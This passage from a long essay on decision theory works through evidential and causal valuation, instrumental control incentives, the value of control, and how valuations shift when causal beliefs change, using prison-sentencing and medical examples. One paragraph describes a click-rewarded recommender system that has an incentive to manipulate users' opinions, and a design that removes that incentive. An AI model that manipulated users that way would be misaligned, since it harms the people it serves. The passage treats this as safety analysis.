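Some philosophers nevertheless think that rational agents should value each option by how good it would be to learn that they had chosen it. Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed, scores an act by the ordinary conditional probabilities of outcomes given that act. Causal decision theory instead requires the dependence of outcomes on acts to be "causal rather than merely evidential", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

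The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives two arguments for the evidential side. The first is that an evidential theory is more economical because it doesn't need the notion of causation, which is notoriously hard to define. The second relies on Jeffrey's principle that the value of something that can come true in more than one way is the average value of those ways, weighted by how likely each would be if it were true. In the variant, "this district sentences harshly" could be true of a rich district, where expected utility is 9 − 4 = 5, or of a poor one, where it is 1 − 4 = −3. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the average is 3.4. For ordinary sentences, the same calculation gives 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The difference is +0.8 again, so anyone who accepts the principle for acts has to accept the evidential valuation.

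Causal theorists reject those weights. Sentencing harshly doesn't make a district richer, so the weight on the district being rich should be the same for both options. Harsh sentences leave the district 4 worse off whether it is rich or poor, and it would be odd to prefer them just because one doesn't know which it is. *Egan and Agents* quotes a similar case from the philosopher Huw Price, in which chocolate does not cause migraines, but the early stage of a migraine causes people to eat chocolate. A chocolate lover who learns this has no reason to give up chocolate, although eating it is still a sign that a migraine is coming.

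Evidentialists can reasonably reply to many such cases that Jeffrey's probabilities are the agent's own, and that she usually has information the survey leaves out. A minister who knows that her district is poor will put the chance of fewer victims at 0.1 with either kind of sentence, so her evidential valuation of harsh sentences is −4, the same as the causal one. Likewise, a chocolate lover who already feels the craving learns nothing more from giving in to it. The reply works less well when the agent doesn't know whether the common cause is present and her choice is evidence that it is. In Newcomb's problem, evidentialists accept that her choice is evidence and advise her to make the one that is good news, pointing out that people who do so tend to end up richer.

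The +0.8 includes wealth that harsh sentences didn't cause, so it is not an instrumental value, regardless of who is right about Newcomb's problem. But someone could still ask why an agent's desires should follow instrumental value in this sense.

### Williams's dominance argument

In *Aptness and means-end coherence*, Williams (2023) begins with the example of a painful massage of the diaphragm, which he doesn't want for its own sake but pays for because of its benefits. He proposes that intrinsic desires set a standard that instrumental desires can meet or fail to meet, much as the facts set a standard for beliefs.

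Williams takes the standard from the philosopher Andrew Bacon. The *actual value* of something is how good the whole world would be, judged by what the agent values, if that thing were true. An instrumental desire is perfectly *apt* if its strength equals this actual value. Williams measures a desire's inaptness by squaring the difference between the two, then adds up the squares over all the agent's desires.

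We can try this on the confounded districts. Harsh sentences make no difference to victims there, so for the deterrence supporter only two cases matter. If there are going to be fewer victims, the actual value of harsh sentences is 10 − 4 = 6 and that of ordinary ones is 10. If not, the values are −4 and 0. The evidential valuation was 3.4 for harsh and 2.6 for ordinary sentences, and the causal valuation was 1 and 5. Their inaptness is:

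| | Evidential (3.4 and 2.6) | Causal (1 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer victims (6 and 10) | 2.6² + 7.4² = 61.52 | 5² + 5² = 50 |
| No fewer victims (−4 and 0) | 7.4² + 2.6² = 61.52 | 5² + 5² = 50 |

The causal valuation is closer to the actual values in both cases. An agent with the evidential desires could know, without learning anything about crime, that the causal desires would fit her own ends better. Williams proves the general result that if an agent's desires are not expectations of actual value under some probability function, another set of desires is more apt in every possible world. With actual value defined as above, causal decision theory prescribes those expectations.

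The proof requires only that an agent's desires fit "some probability function", which need not match her own beliefs. Desires of 6 and 10 would meet this requirement even if she thought fewer victims only 50% likely, because they are right for someone who is certain of fewer victims. Williams therefore adds the premise that the weights guiding a rational agent's choices are her degrees of belief. He also considers scoring beliefs and desires together, which would make this premise unnecessary. But then the result could depend on the units used to measure desire, since multiplying every utility by 10 multiplies inaptness by 100 and leaves the inaccuracy of her beliefs unchanged.

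A committed evidentialist can object earlier in the argument, to the definition of actual value. Actual value is defined by what *would* happen if the courts sentenced harshly, which already favours the causal side. Williams notes that if we instead use what happens if they *do* sentence harshly, a parallel proof supports a non-causal theory. That proof doesn't help Jeffrey's own theory, because Bacon showed that its valuations are not expectations of any actual value that is independent of the agent's beliefs. So the causal argument won't persuade someone who thinks desires ought to track good news, but it gives a good reason to calculate with do(X=x) to anyone who agrees that wanting a policy should match what the policy would bring about.

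### What the graph shows without the numbers

The arrows in a causal diagram are sometimes enough to rule out an instrumental value. Everitt and colleagues (2021) say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, giving X alone the value it would have had under some other decision would change expected utility. They identify this with Pearl's indirect effect of the decision through X.

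For the deterrence supporter, the optimal policy is harsh sentences, with an expected utility of 4. If deterrence alone fell back to its level under ordinary sentences, expected utility would drop to 3 − 4 = −1, so there is an incentive on D. There is also an incentive on S, because removing the suffering alone would raise expected utility to 8. The name is a little misleading here, because the supporter does not want to make prisoners suffer. The definition requires only that the influence on X raise or lower expected utility.

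Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In the original prison graph, D, V and S all lie on such paths. In the confounded districts, no path leads from P to V, so sentencing can't be a means of protecting people. This holds whatever the probabilities and weights are, and however strong the correlation is, as long as the agent believes the graph.

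If there is a path, the theorem guarantees only that *some* set of equations for the graph produces the incentive, and the actual equations may not. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the example of a combination lock that opens at 9-9. If the first digit is wrongly set to 8, the second digit makes no difference, although the graph still has a path from it to the open lock. The graph also can't show that the 5 from protecting people outweighs the 4 from suffering. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion can't compare the strength of incentives.

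They developed it for machine learning systems, where a designer may know which variables affect which, but not by how much. In their example, a system chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so changing those opinions could be a way to get more clicks. The designer could instead reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions.

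Carey's thesis also distinguishes intended effects from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends to influence something if a rejected option with the same effect on that thing would have been at least as good as the chosen one. For the deterrence supporter, ordinary sentences with the deterrence of harsh ones would be worth 8, more than the 4 that harsh sentences are worth, so the deterrence is intended. Ordinary sentences with the suffering of harsh ones would be worth 3 − 4 = −1, so the suffering is a side effect. A man whose only end is that offenders suffer would intend the suffering, though the courts might do exactly the same thing.

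### The value of control

A variable's usefulness depends partly on whether the agent can influence it. Shachter and Heckerman ask what that influence would be worth and distinguish three measures. The *value of do* is the most an agent should pay to have a variable set to its best value. The *value of control* is the most she should pay to choose how the variable responds to its causes. The *value of revelation* is how much better off she would be if she learned that the variable had its best value.

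The power to guarantee deterrence is worth 5 units of utility to the deterrence supporter. Without it, his best option is harsh sentences, which yield 4. With it, he would switch to ordinary sentences and get 10 × 0.9 = 9. Of the 5 units he gains, 1 comes from additional deterrence and 4 come from no longer having to make prisoners suffer. The retributivist already gets 9 from harsh sentences and would keep them if he had the power, for a total of 9 − 4 + 5 = 10. The power is therefore worth only 1 to him, even though they both value deterrence itself at 8.

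An agent may also value control over things that its decision can't affect. In the variant, sentencing doesn't make a district rich, so there is no instrumental control incentive on wealth. Yet making a district rich would raise the chance of fewer victims from 0.5 to 0.9, so the power to do so is worth 4. According to Shachter and Heckerman, all three measures are equal for a variable without causes in the model, such as wealth. Learning that a district is rich is therefore as good as making it rich. Sentencing does have a cause in the model, so learning about it and intervening on it differ in value.

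The value of do and the value of control can also differ. In one of Shachter and Heckerman's examples, a firm uses a demand forecast to decide how much stock to hold. Fixing the forecast at "highest demand" is worth nothing, because the forecast would no longer provide any information, but making it respond more accurately to real demand could be worth a great deal.

These calculations also assume that the intervention affects other things only through the variable it sets. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate how this assumption can fail with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. The deterrence supporter's 5 is the value of deterrence achieved without side effects. If a government achieved it by putting a police officer in every home, he would need a larger graph to calculate the value of that policy.

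## What happens to valuations when causal beliefs change?

Suppose the deterrence supporter reads research and concludes that long sentences deter would-be offenders less than he had assumed. He will value long sentences less, but he has no reason to value deterrence less, and he still wants fewer victims. The causal graph shows which of his valuations should change, and the invented numbers show by how much.

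In general, if an agent's intrinsic values stay fixed, its valuation of X changes only if its beliefs change about a causal path from X to something it values intrinsically. These can be beliefs about a mechanism on that path or, where causes interact, about the other causes that act along it.

The formula for a valuation subtracts the expected utilities of two interventions on X. Beliefs about why X happens don't affect the result, because interventions cut the arrows into X. If the supporter learns that judges sentence more harshly before elections, his valuation of harsh sentences stays at +1. Variables that X doesn't affect have the same probabilities under both interventions, so whatever they add to utility by themselves cancels out. Effects of X also add nothing if the agent doesn't care about them or anything they lead to, so the supporter's valuation wouldn't change if he learned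 that harsh sentences raise the demand for prison uniforms.

Interactions complicate this. Suppose he believes that harsh sentences raise the chance of deterrence by 0.75 in districts with effective police and by 0.25 elsewhere, and that three quarters of districts have effective police. The average rise is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, as before. If he then learns that only a quarter of districts have effective police, the average falls to 0.375, and harsh sentences go from +1 to 8 × 0.375 − 4 = −1. This happens even though his beliefs about what harsh sentences do in each kind of district haven't changed, and sentencing has no influence on the police. If effective policing added the same amount of deterrence under both kinds of sentence, the news would lower the value of both options equally and the +1 would not change.

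Causes can also interact in the utility function. Suppose the retributivist's term for desert is 5PG, where P is punishment and G is guilt. If he comes to think that one prisoner in ten is innocent, the expected value of punishment as desert falls from 5 to 4.5. He still values deserved punishment just as much, but he expects less of the punishment to be deserved.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because changes in belief can cancel out. If the supporter lowers their estimate of the chance of deterrence by 0.125 for both harsh and ordinary sentences, the difference between the two estimates is still 0.625 and harsh sentences are still worth +1. Feelings that depend on desires are also an exception. The woman who could value her choir at either 1 or 9 might switch between the two values without learning anything, unless the graph has a separate variable for how much she wants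 to sing.

### The supporter changes his mind

Suppose the research persuades the supporter that the chance of deterrence under harsh sentences is only 0.375, not 0.875. The chance of fewer victims under harsh sentences falls from 0.8 to 0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.1 = 0.4, so their expected utility is 10 × 0.4 − 4 = 0. Ordinary sentences still yield 3. The value of harsh sentences relative to ordinary ones has therefore fallen from +1 to −3, and he should now oppose them. Deterrence is still worth 8, because he hasn't changed his mind about how it affects the chance of fewer victims.

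Suppose instead that he keeps his old belief about sentences but revises the next link, from deterrence to fewer victims. Perhaps many of the offences that the threat of prison prevents turn out to have no victims. Deterrence now raises the chance of fewer victims from 0.1 to only 0.5, so its value halves, to 0.4 × 10 = 4. Harsh sentences are then worth 0.625 × 4 = 2.5 for their deterrent effect, minus 4 for the suffering, or −1.5 overall.

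| Belief | Deterrence | Harsh sentences (deterrence supporter) | Harsh sentences (retributivist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 | +1 | +6 |
| Harsh sentences deter less | 8 | −3 | +2 |
| Deterrence protects less | 4 | −1.5 | +3.5 |
| Both | 4 | −3.5 | +1.5 |

When an agent changes its beliefs about a causal mechanism, it changes how much it values whatever acts through that mechanism, but not how much it values whatever comes later on the causal path. For example, someone who stops believing that prisons deter crime may lose all faith in prisons and still value deterrence as much as before.

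The last row shows that the combined effect of two changes of belief may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Separately, they lower the value of harsh sentences by 4 points and 2.5 points, but together they lower it by only 4.5. Once harsh sentences deter few people, it matters less how many victims a given amount of deterrence spares.

The retributivist's valuation of harsh sentences falls by as many points as the deterrence supporter's in every row, but he never changes sides. Even if harsh sentences had no effect on deterrence, they would be worth 5 − 4 = +1 to him. He would oppose them only if their chance of deterrence were below 0.125, compared with 0.25 for ordinary sentences. The deterrence supporter changes sides as soon as that chance drops below 0.75. If an opinion poll asked both men only whether they supported harsh sentences, the results would suggest that the research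 had persuaded one and had no effect on the other, even though both had learned the same thing from it.

Causal beliefs can change in more drastic ways than this. Suppose long sentences turn out to make prisoners lose their jobs and families, and more of them reoffend after release as a result. The supporter has to add a path from harsh sentences to victims that bypasses deterrence, and the value of harsh sentences falls by the amount of harm that path adds. His utility function already includes victims, so it doesn't need to change. If the harm were instead to the prisoners' children, whom the function doesn't include, he would also have to consider whether to add a term for them. Many formal models don't allow for such discoveries. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues note in *Preference Change* that most models of rational action define all possible states and actions in advance, and they propose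 a model in which preferences can change when unforeseen possibilities are discovered.

An arrow may also turn out to point the other way. The supporter might discover that courts in peaceful places have time to pursue every case to the maximum, while overloaded courts settle for lighter sentences. Low crime would then lead to harsh sentences, though the crime figures could look the same as when he believed the reverse. He has to draw an arrow from V to P and remove the one from P to D, since the graph would otherwise contain a loop. Harsh sentences lose all their protective value, leaving only the −4 for suffering. Having fewer victims still has a weight of 10 in his utility function, but he values it slightly less overall because it now brings harsher sentences and more suffering for prisoners.

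### Uncertainty between models

So far the supporter has moved from one certainty to another. More realistically, he might be unsure which model is right. Let q be his credence (his degree of belief) that the original, strong-deterrence model is correct, with the rest on the weak model, where the chance of deterrence under harsh sentences is 0.375. Harsh sentences are worth +1 in the first model and −3 in the second, so to him they are worth:

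q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−3) = 4q − 3

This is zero at q = 0.75. He can think the strong model is twice as likely as the weak one (q = 0.67) and still oppose harsh sentences, because he would lose three times as much by adopting them wrongly as he would gain by adopting them rightly. If q falls from 0.76 to 0.74, the value goes from +0.04 to −0.04 and his vote changes, so a reversal of support does not show that anybody's beliefs have changed much. For the retributivist, the formula is 4q + 2, which is positive for every q.

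When an agent is uncertain about several links, it has to average its valuations over whole models. Suppose the supporter gives equal credence to the original model, where harsh sentences are worth +1, and to the model in the table's last row, where both links are weak and harsh sentences are worth −3.5. The average is −1.25. If he averaged each link separately, he would put the rise in deterrence at 0.375 and its effect on the chance of fewer victims at 0.6, which gives 0.375 × 0.6 × 10 − 4 = −1.75. That is wrong because he believes the links are either both strong or both weak.

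### Learning from what happens

Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that acts under this kind of uncertainty and learns from the results. The agent assigns a probability to each causal model it considers possible. Each action consists of an intervention and a set of variables that the agent then observes. The immediate value of an action is its expected utility averaged over the models, the calculation that gave 4q − 3. After each action, the agent multiplies each model's probability by the probability of the observed values under that model, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

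Take a minister who has the deterrence supporter's ends and a credence of 0.8 in the strong model. Harsh sentences are worth 4 × 0.8 − 3 = +0.2 to her, so she introduces them in a district for a year, and the number of victims doesn't fall. The chance of this was 0.2 according to the strong model and 0.6 according to the weak one. Her new credence in the strong model is:

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.28 ≈ 0.57

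Harsh sentences are now worth about −0.71 to her, and she abandons them after one bad year. If there had been fewer victims, her credence would have risen to 0.89 and the value of harsh sentences to about +0.56. The calculation relies on her having imposed the sentences herself, since evidence from a district that already sentenced harshly might be confounded.

This kind of updating fails when the agent observes something it had thought impossible. A model that starts with probability 0 stays at 0, and if no model with a positive probability could have produced the observation, the formula divides 0 by 0. Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent a *conditional probability system*, which contains a separate probability distribution for every set of models. After such an observation, the agent works out which models could have produced it and adopts the distribution for that set. The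 agent need not be conscious of these distributions, which Halpern and colleagues treat as the analyst's description of how the agent would react to a surprise it does not anticipate.

The system can represent agents that revise their beliefs in different ways. One agent is sure of the causal graph but not of the exact equations, and reconsiders the graph only when no equations on it fit the data. Another is always certain of a single model and replaces it when it fails. Halpern and colleagues think that people may resemble the second agent, and they cite an argument by Bramley and others that people keep one hypothesis about the whole causal structure and alter it piece by piece. If so, a person certain of the strong model would keep a valuation of +1 until they abandoned that model, and the valuation might then drop straight to −3 instead of moving gradually along the line 4q − 3.

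The governor who paid for dead cobras is an agent of this kind. His model left out snake breeding and gave the growth of the snake population a probability of 0, so when the population grows, he switches to the model that includes breeding. He had expected the bounty to have a utility of −1, which is 1 better than the −2 of doing nothing. Its actual utility is −5, which is 3 worse than doing nothing, so he withdraws it. He reaches the truth in one step only because his reserve belief in this example is the correct model. If his reserve belief had been that snakes had come in from the neighbouring province, he might have raised the bounty.

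### Why a false valuation can last

The action that the governor mistakenly preferred also exposed his mistake. Halpern and colleagues contrast him with the Aition, an imaginary tribe who perform an elaborate ritual before every dawn because they believe their god would otherwise stop the sun from rising. In their model, performing the ritual yields a utility of 9 and skipping it yields 0. They perform it and the sun rises, as they expected. The correct model, in which the sun rises anyway, also predicts a sunrise on every morning they perform the ritual. They could distinguish the two models only by skipping the ritual, and they see no reason to risk that.

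Halpern and colleagues define a *steady state* as a pairing of beliefs and an action in which the action is the best one according to the beliefs, and its results give the agent no reason to change those beliefs. The agent will therefore repeat the action. The beliefs only have to fit the evidence that the agent's own choices produce, so they can be false.

The minister can also reach a steady state, even though she was never certain of anything. After the bad year she returns to ordinary sentences, which have a 0.3 chance of leading to fewer victims under both models. Each outcome is therefore equally likely under either model, and her credence stays at 0.57. If the strong model is true, she will keep valuing harsh sentences at −0.71, although they are worth +1 by her own ends. This will happen to one such minister in five, because even under the strong model the first year has a 0.2 chance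 of going badly.

She could escape by experimenting. In the model, an agent values an action for its immediate utility and for the better choices its results will allow, with later periods counting for less. But one good year of harsh sentences would raise the minister's credence only to 0.73, just below the 0.75 she needs, so if she plans a single year ahead, she will see no point in trying them. A minister who gave enough weight to the distant future would try them again. The Aition wouldn't experiment however patient they were, because they are certain of their model and expect to learn nothing.

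Halpern and colleagues then consider an agent that suspects its list of models is incomplete. It can't imagine what is missing, but it assigns each action some probability of a surprise and puts a value on being surprised. An Aition like this might skip the ritual once to see what happened. The agent weighs the value of a surprise against the payoffs it already expects, so the possibility of surprise affects its choice most when the familiar options look poor. People who believe their policy works well have the least incentive to test it, whether or not they are right.

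If chance plays no part and the agent starts by considering the true model possible, it always reaches a steady state, because each change in its beliefs rules out at least one of finitely many models. With chance involved, an agent may never settle. In another of their examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two options, right and left, each of which pays either 1 or nothing. She is sure that one pays 75% of the time and the other 50%, but not which is which. In fact, both pay 50% of the time. While she chooses right, it pays half the time, as she would expect if left were the better option. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of right by 1.5 and each failure halves them, so one success and one failure together reduce the odds by a quarter. She eventually switches to left, finds that it also pays only half the time, and switches back. Both of her models allow every result she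 sees, so she is never forced to look for a third.

An observer who saw her preference reverse repeatedly might call her fickle, though neither her ends nor the world had changed. If prison and treatment were equally good, a minister convinced that one must be clearly better could alternate between them for the same reason.

All this assumes an agent that recalculates its valuations whenever its beliefs change, which people often don't do. The supporter could accept the research on deterrence when he reads it but keep voting for harsh sentences out of habit, because he never considers the two together. His valuation would then have outlasted the belief that justified it, and more evidence about prisons might not change it.

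### Jeffrey's desirabilities and Bradley's kinematics

Philosophers had studied how preferences respond to beliefs long before Halpern and colleagues put the question in terms of causal models. In Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, a proposition's *desirability* is its value as news. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) works out how desirabilities should change when probabilities do. He starts from two kinds of belief change that correspond closely to the two halves of the general condition on valuations.

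The first concerns what to expect if A is true. If B becomes more probable given A, A becomes more desirable if and only if the agent prefers A with B to A without B. For example, someone who learns that red wine reduces the risk of a heart attack but white wine doesn't may come to prefer red. The supporter's loss of faith in prisons is the same kind of change in the opposite direction.

In the second kind, neither A nor B makes the other more or less likely, but one affects how good the other is. Bradley plans to take his children to the park if he gets away from work early. A forecast of dry weather makes leaving early more attractive but no more likely. This corresponds to the cases of the police and the innocent prisoners, where the news was about something that sentencing does not affect.

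Bradley first proposes that, in such cases, a rise in the probability of A makes B more desirable if and only if the agent prefers A with B to A without B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the same condition, with the example of a lottery prize, a trip to Florida, whose appeal depends on the weather. The condition can't be quite right. A winner may well prefer a wet week in Florida to a wet week at home, but the trip still becomes less attractive as rain becomes more likely. Bradley's own derivation yields a better condition, which uses the *conditional value* of B given A, or what B adds once A is given:

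v(B | A) = v(A and B) − v(A)

Bradley calls this conditional desirability. The formula assumes that a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0, since it is not news. B becomes more desirable if probability shifts towards circumstances in which its conditional value is above average. A trip to Florida adds less than usual if it rains, so a forecast of rain counts against the trip.

Desirabilities measure how much better or worse a piece of news is than what the agent already expected, so an option's desirability can change even when the agent learns nothing about that option. Suppose the supporter thinks the courts are equally likely to choose harsh or ordinary sentences. In the original model these yield 4 and 3, so he expects 3.5, and their desirabilities are +0.5 and −0.5. After he learns that harsh sentences deter less, the yields are 0 and 3, he expects 1.5, and the desirabilities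 are −1.5 and +1.5. Ordinary sentences have become 2 points more desirable although he has learned nothing about them. Bradley's formula for the new desirabilities includes a term for this, which he describes as the amount by which the world has proved better or worse than the agent believed. The term is the same for every option, so it cancels when the supporter compares them. The difference between harsh and ordinary sentences therefore goes from +1 to −3, the same change as in the yields.

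The agreement is possible because nothing confounds sentences and victims in the original graph, so the probabilities given harsh sentences equal those under an intervention. These probabilities differ in the confounded districts, which is why harsh sentences had an evidential value of +0.8 there but a causal value of −4. Suppose the supporter now learns that the records were wrong and that rich and poor districts are equally likely to sentence harshly. The evidential value falls to −4 because a harsh sentence is no longer a sign of wealth. The causal value stays at −4 because he has changed his mind only about why districts sentence harshly, which is irrelevant under an intervention. The general condition on valuations therefore does not hold for Jeffrey's desirabilities, which can change with beliefs about a thing's causes as well as its effects.

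Bradley also needs an assumption to play the role of fixed ends. This assumption, *rigidity*, is that what an agent wants on the supposition that A is true should not depend on how probable A is. For example, a dinner guest may prefer to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. If he learns that they are serving fish, he should adopt the preference he already had for that case. Bradley proves that an agent whose conditional preferences stay fixed in this way, and whose preferences are coherent before and after the change, must revise its beliefs and desires by his formula.

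He accepts that rigidity may not always hold. People who learn about the effects of alcohol by drinking it, or discover a snake in the house by standing on it, may change in ways that don't follow from the information alone. He also points out that learning what an action leads to can make the action itself more or less likely. In one of his examples, friends who love sailing invite him to the seaside, and he declines because he would rather stay at home than go boating. Then he hears on the radio that the waves are too high for boats, which makes a day at the seaside with his friends appealing. But he stays at home, because they have probably heard the same report and not gone, and the worst outcome for him is to be at the seaside without them.

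A minister has to reason similarly if she reads in the newspaper that prisons are so full that most long sentences end early. She learns that prisoners given long sentences suffer less than she thought, which, taken alone, makes harsh sentences look more humane. But would-be offenders can read the newspaper too, and they will find the threat less frightening. She should therefore lower her estimate of the chance of deterrence before she recalculates the value of harsh sentences, and she may end up valuing them more or less than before. Bradley offers a step-by-step procedure for such problems, but he leaves the crucial steps, such as guessing what others now believe, to judgement.

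### Changes of belief and changes of taste

The literature on preference change distinguishes changes that result from changed beliefs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *doxastic*, from changes in basic preferences, which it calls *valuational*. The change is doxastic when someone stops preferring fluoride toothpaste because they no longer believe that fluoride prevents cavities, and valuational when someone simply grows tired of one brand of mustard and starts to like another. In a causal model, a doxastic change alters the graph, the equations or the probabilities, while a valuational change alters the utility function.

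Valuational changes are harder to model, because one new preference may not determine the others. If a person used to rank three mustards A, B, C and now prefers C to A, the new order could be C, A, B or C, B, A. In the prison example, by contrast, once the supporter lowered his estimate of the chance of deterrence to 0.375, the graph determined the new value of every policy he might consider.

In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker tried to do without valuational change altogether. They argued that stable preferences, together with changes in prices, incomes and information, could explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising, which all look like changes of taste. Bradley assesses this thesis in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) by comparing models that hold different things fixed. In the strictest, only the agent's information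 changes. The second also allows changes in the beliefs the agent uses to interpret information, but keeps its fundamental desires fixed. The third is more general still. The minister who lost faith in harsh sentences after a bad year fits the strictest model, because she only applied probabilities she already had. A retributivist who stopped caring about desert, so that w fell from 5 to 0, would fit neither of the first two.

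An economist defending the thesis could say that the person had always valued punishment for some further effect, perhaps a sense of order, and had stopped believing in that effect. One can nearly always invent such a belief, so this redescription explains little without separate evidence that the person held it. Dietrich and List (2011) likewise object that standard models of rational choice leave no room for genuine preference change, and develop an alternative. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff considers Bradley's approach unrealistic and argues that it neglects an important mechanism of change and ignores relevant information, such as how similar the options are.

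One experience can change both a person's causal beliefs and his intrinsic values. If the deterrence supporter spent a night in a crowded cell, he might discover that prisoners suffer more than he had thought, and he might also start to care more about their suffering. Either change would lower his valuation of harsh sentences. If the term for suffering went from −4 to −6, his valuation would drop from +1 to −1, whether he had learned that the suffering was 50% greater or had come to care about it 50% more.

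## When the causal graph changes, must the utility function change too?

The deterrence supporter gave up his belief in harsh sentences but kept his utility function, U = 10V − 4S. The philosopher Olav Vassend argues that when an agent's causal graph changes, some of its utilities may have to change too. His claim can be consistent with this example because "utility function" can mean two things.

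"Utility function" can mean a function over *complete states*, which fix the value of every variable in the graph. U is such a function. It represents the agent's ends, and the agent needs no causal beliefs to score a complete state because there are no variables left to infer.

"Utility function" can also mean a function over *partial descriptions*, such as "the courts impose harsh sentences", which leave some variables open. The score then depends on what the agent expects of the open variables. Jeffrey's desirabilities are scores of this kind, and even philosophers can forget that these desirabilities depend on belief. In 1988, David Lewis argued against the thesis that to desire something is to believe it good. *Desire Expectation Invariance* traces his argument to the assumption that a proposition's desirability doesn't depend on its probability, which contradicts the decision theory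 Lewis was using.

Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, uses a headache pill as an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that relief is worth 6, that taking the pill costs 1, and that the pill relieves a headache half the time. The graph and the utility function are:

pill → relief ← headache

U = 6 × relief − 1 × pill

| Value of taking the pill | With a headache | Without one |
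|---|---|---|
| The pill works half the time | 0.5 × 6 − 1 = +2 | −1 |
| The pill has no effect | −1 | −1 |

A woman who learns that the pill has no effect removes the arrow from the pill to relief. The pill's value when she has a headache falls from +2 to −1, and its value no longer depends on whether she has one. Her utility function over complete states doesn't change, since relief would still be worth 6 if something else caused it. So her utilities for partial descriptions have to change with the graph, but those for complete states don't, at least while the new graph still contains everything she values.

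### The Value Causal Markov Condition

Vassend proposes a rule for which utilities may depend on which variables, given a causal graph. He starts from conditional value, which Bradley also uses:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

If having a headache and taking nothing scores 0, the conditional value of the pill given a headache is 2 − 0 = 2.

Vassend proves that conditional value must be a difference between utilities if it meets a few requirements. Utility scales have no natural zero, so adding 100 to every utility should leave conditional values unchanged, which means they can depend only on the gap between u(x, y) and u(y). The scales have no natural unit either, so doubling every utility should double the conditional values. The function that converts this gap into conditional value could still have a kink at zero, with losses counting more steeply than gains. Vassend rules this out by requiring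 the function to be smooth at zero, which is the least obvious of his requirements.

Under the *Value Causal Markov Condition*, once a variable's direct effects are given, its conditional value does not depend on variables that are not among its causes. In the pill example, relief is the only direct effect of taking the pill, so once we know whether relief came, taking the pill adds −1 whether or not there was a headache. The headache affects the value of taking the pill only by giving the pill something to relieve.

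This fails if the modeller leaves relief out. The pill then has no effects in the graph, so the condition would require it to have the same value with and without a headache, but its value is +2 with a headache and −1 without one. Vassend therefore applies the condition only to graphs with *value sufficiency*, meaning that they include every shared effect of any two of their variables.

His main example is medical. An antibiotic can relieve a patient's symptoms and can also cause an adverse reaction. Both affect how long the patient stays in hospital and how well the patient is in the end, and a risk factor makes the reaction more likely:

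antibiotic → relief, reaction  
risk factor → reaction  
relief, reaction → stay, welfare  
stay → welfare

Two further variables influence the decision to give the antibiotic and the chance of relief. The antibiotic is worth less to a patient with the risk factor, which the condition allows because both the antibiotic and the risk factor can cause a reaction. But once we know whether the patient has had a reaction and felt relief, the value of having given the drug no longer depends on the risk factor. If researchers then found that the risk factor does not cause reactions, the condition would require the doctor to ignore it altogether. If the doctor kept withholding the antibiotic from those patients, the doctor's utilities would no longer fit the graph.

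### Why accept it?

Vassend derives the condition from three premises. *Child mediation* concerns remote effects. The antibiotic affects the patient's welfare only through relief or the reaction, so once these are given, learning about welfare should not change what the antibiotic itself adds. *Utility modularity* is the premise that if an intervention leaves the arrows in a part of the graph unchanged, it also leaves the utilities there unchanged. The *CDT property*, which Vassend names after causal decision theory, is the premise that once all the effects of an intervention are given, things it doesn't affect make no difference to its value.

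In the antibiotic example, the proof covers any variables that are not among the antibiotic's causes. Some of these are remote effects, which child mediation makes irrelevant. The rest are not effects at all, and the CDT property makes them irrelevant in the graph where someone has set the antibiotic from outside. Modularity extends that result to the original graph, because the intervention removed only the arrows from the antibiotic's causes. For the same reason, the proof doesn't cover the causes themselves, and the condition excludes them.

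Most people would accept child mediation for a graph that includes all shared effects. The CDT property is more contentious, and Vassend says only that it is appealing in many economic, political and medical decisions. He presents the three premises as sufficient for his condition, not as necessary.

### A sum of local terms

If the condition holds, total utility splits into one term for each variable, its conditional value given its direct effects:

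u(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σ u(Xᵢ | direct effects of Xᵢ)

This holds for any set of variables that includes all the direct effects of its members. Vassend proves that the formula is equivalent to the original condition. The prison graph, P → D → V and P → S, has four terms:

u(V) = 10V  
u(S) = −4S  
u(D | V) = 0  
u(P | D, S) = wP

The local terms add up to U. Deterrence has a local term of 0 because it adds nothing to U once the number of victims is given. A variable's local term is therefore close to its intrinsic value, and a variable with a local term of 0 can still have plenty of instrumental value.

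Probabilities split up in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition*, a probability distribution that meets the ordinary Markov condition is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. Vassend's formula uses a sum instead of a product and effects instead of causes, so an agent works out how much things are worth from effects back to causes, the opposite direction from probabilities.

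This duality gives him many results with little extra work. Reversing every arrow in a graph turns the standard test for probabilistic independence into a test for value independence, which he calls *v-separation*. Two effects of one cause, such as the spots and the banana craving that both come from a potassium deficiency, are correlated until we learn about the cause. Similarly, when two causes share an effect, as the pill and the headache do, the value of each depends on the other until we learn about the effect. Learning about a shared cause can also make the value of one effect depend on another. For example, if we know a patient received the antibiotic, relief may partly make up for a reaction.

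Vassend proves that v-separation is enough to identify every value independence that the graph alone guarantees. To prove this, he uses the logarithm of a probability distribution on the reversed graph as a utility function, since logarithms turn products into sums. He also derives a version of the Bellman equation, which engineers use to plan a sequence of decisions by working back from the last one. In his version, for a simple chain of states where each state's term depends only on that state, the value of the chain is the reward from its first state plus the value of the rest.

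### Asking for values in order

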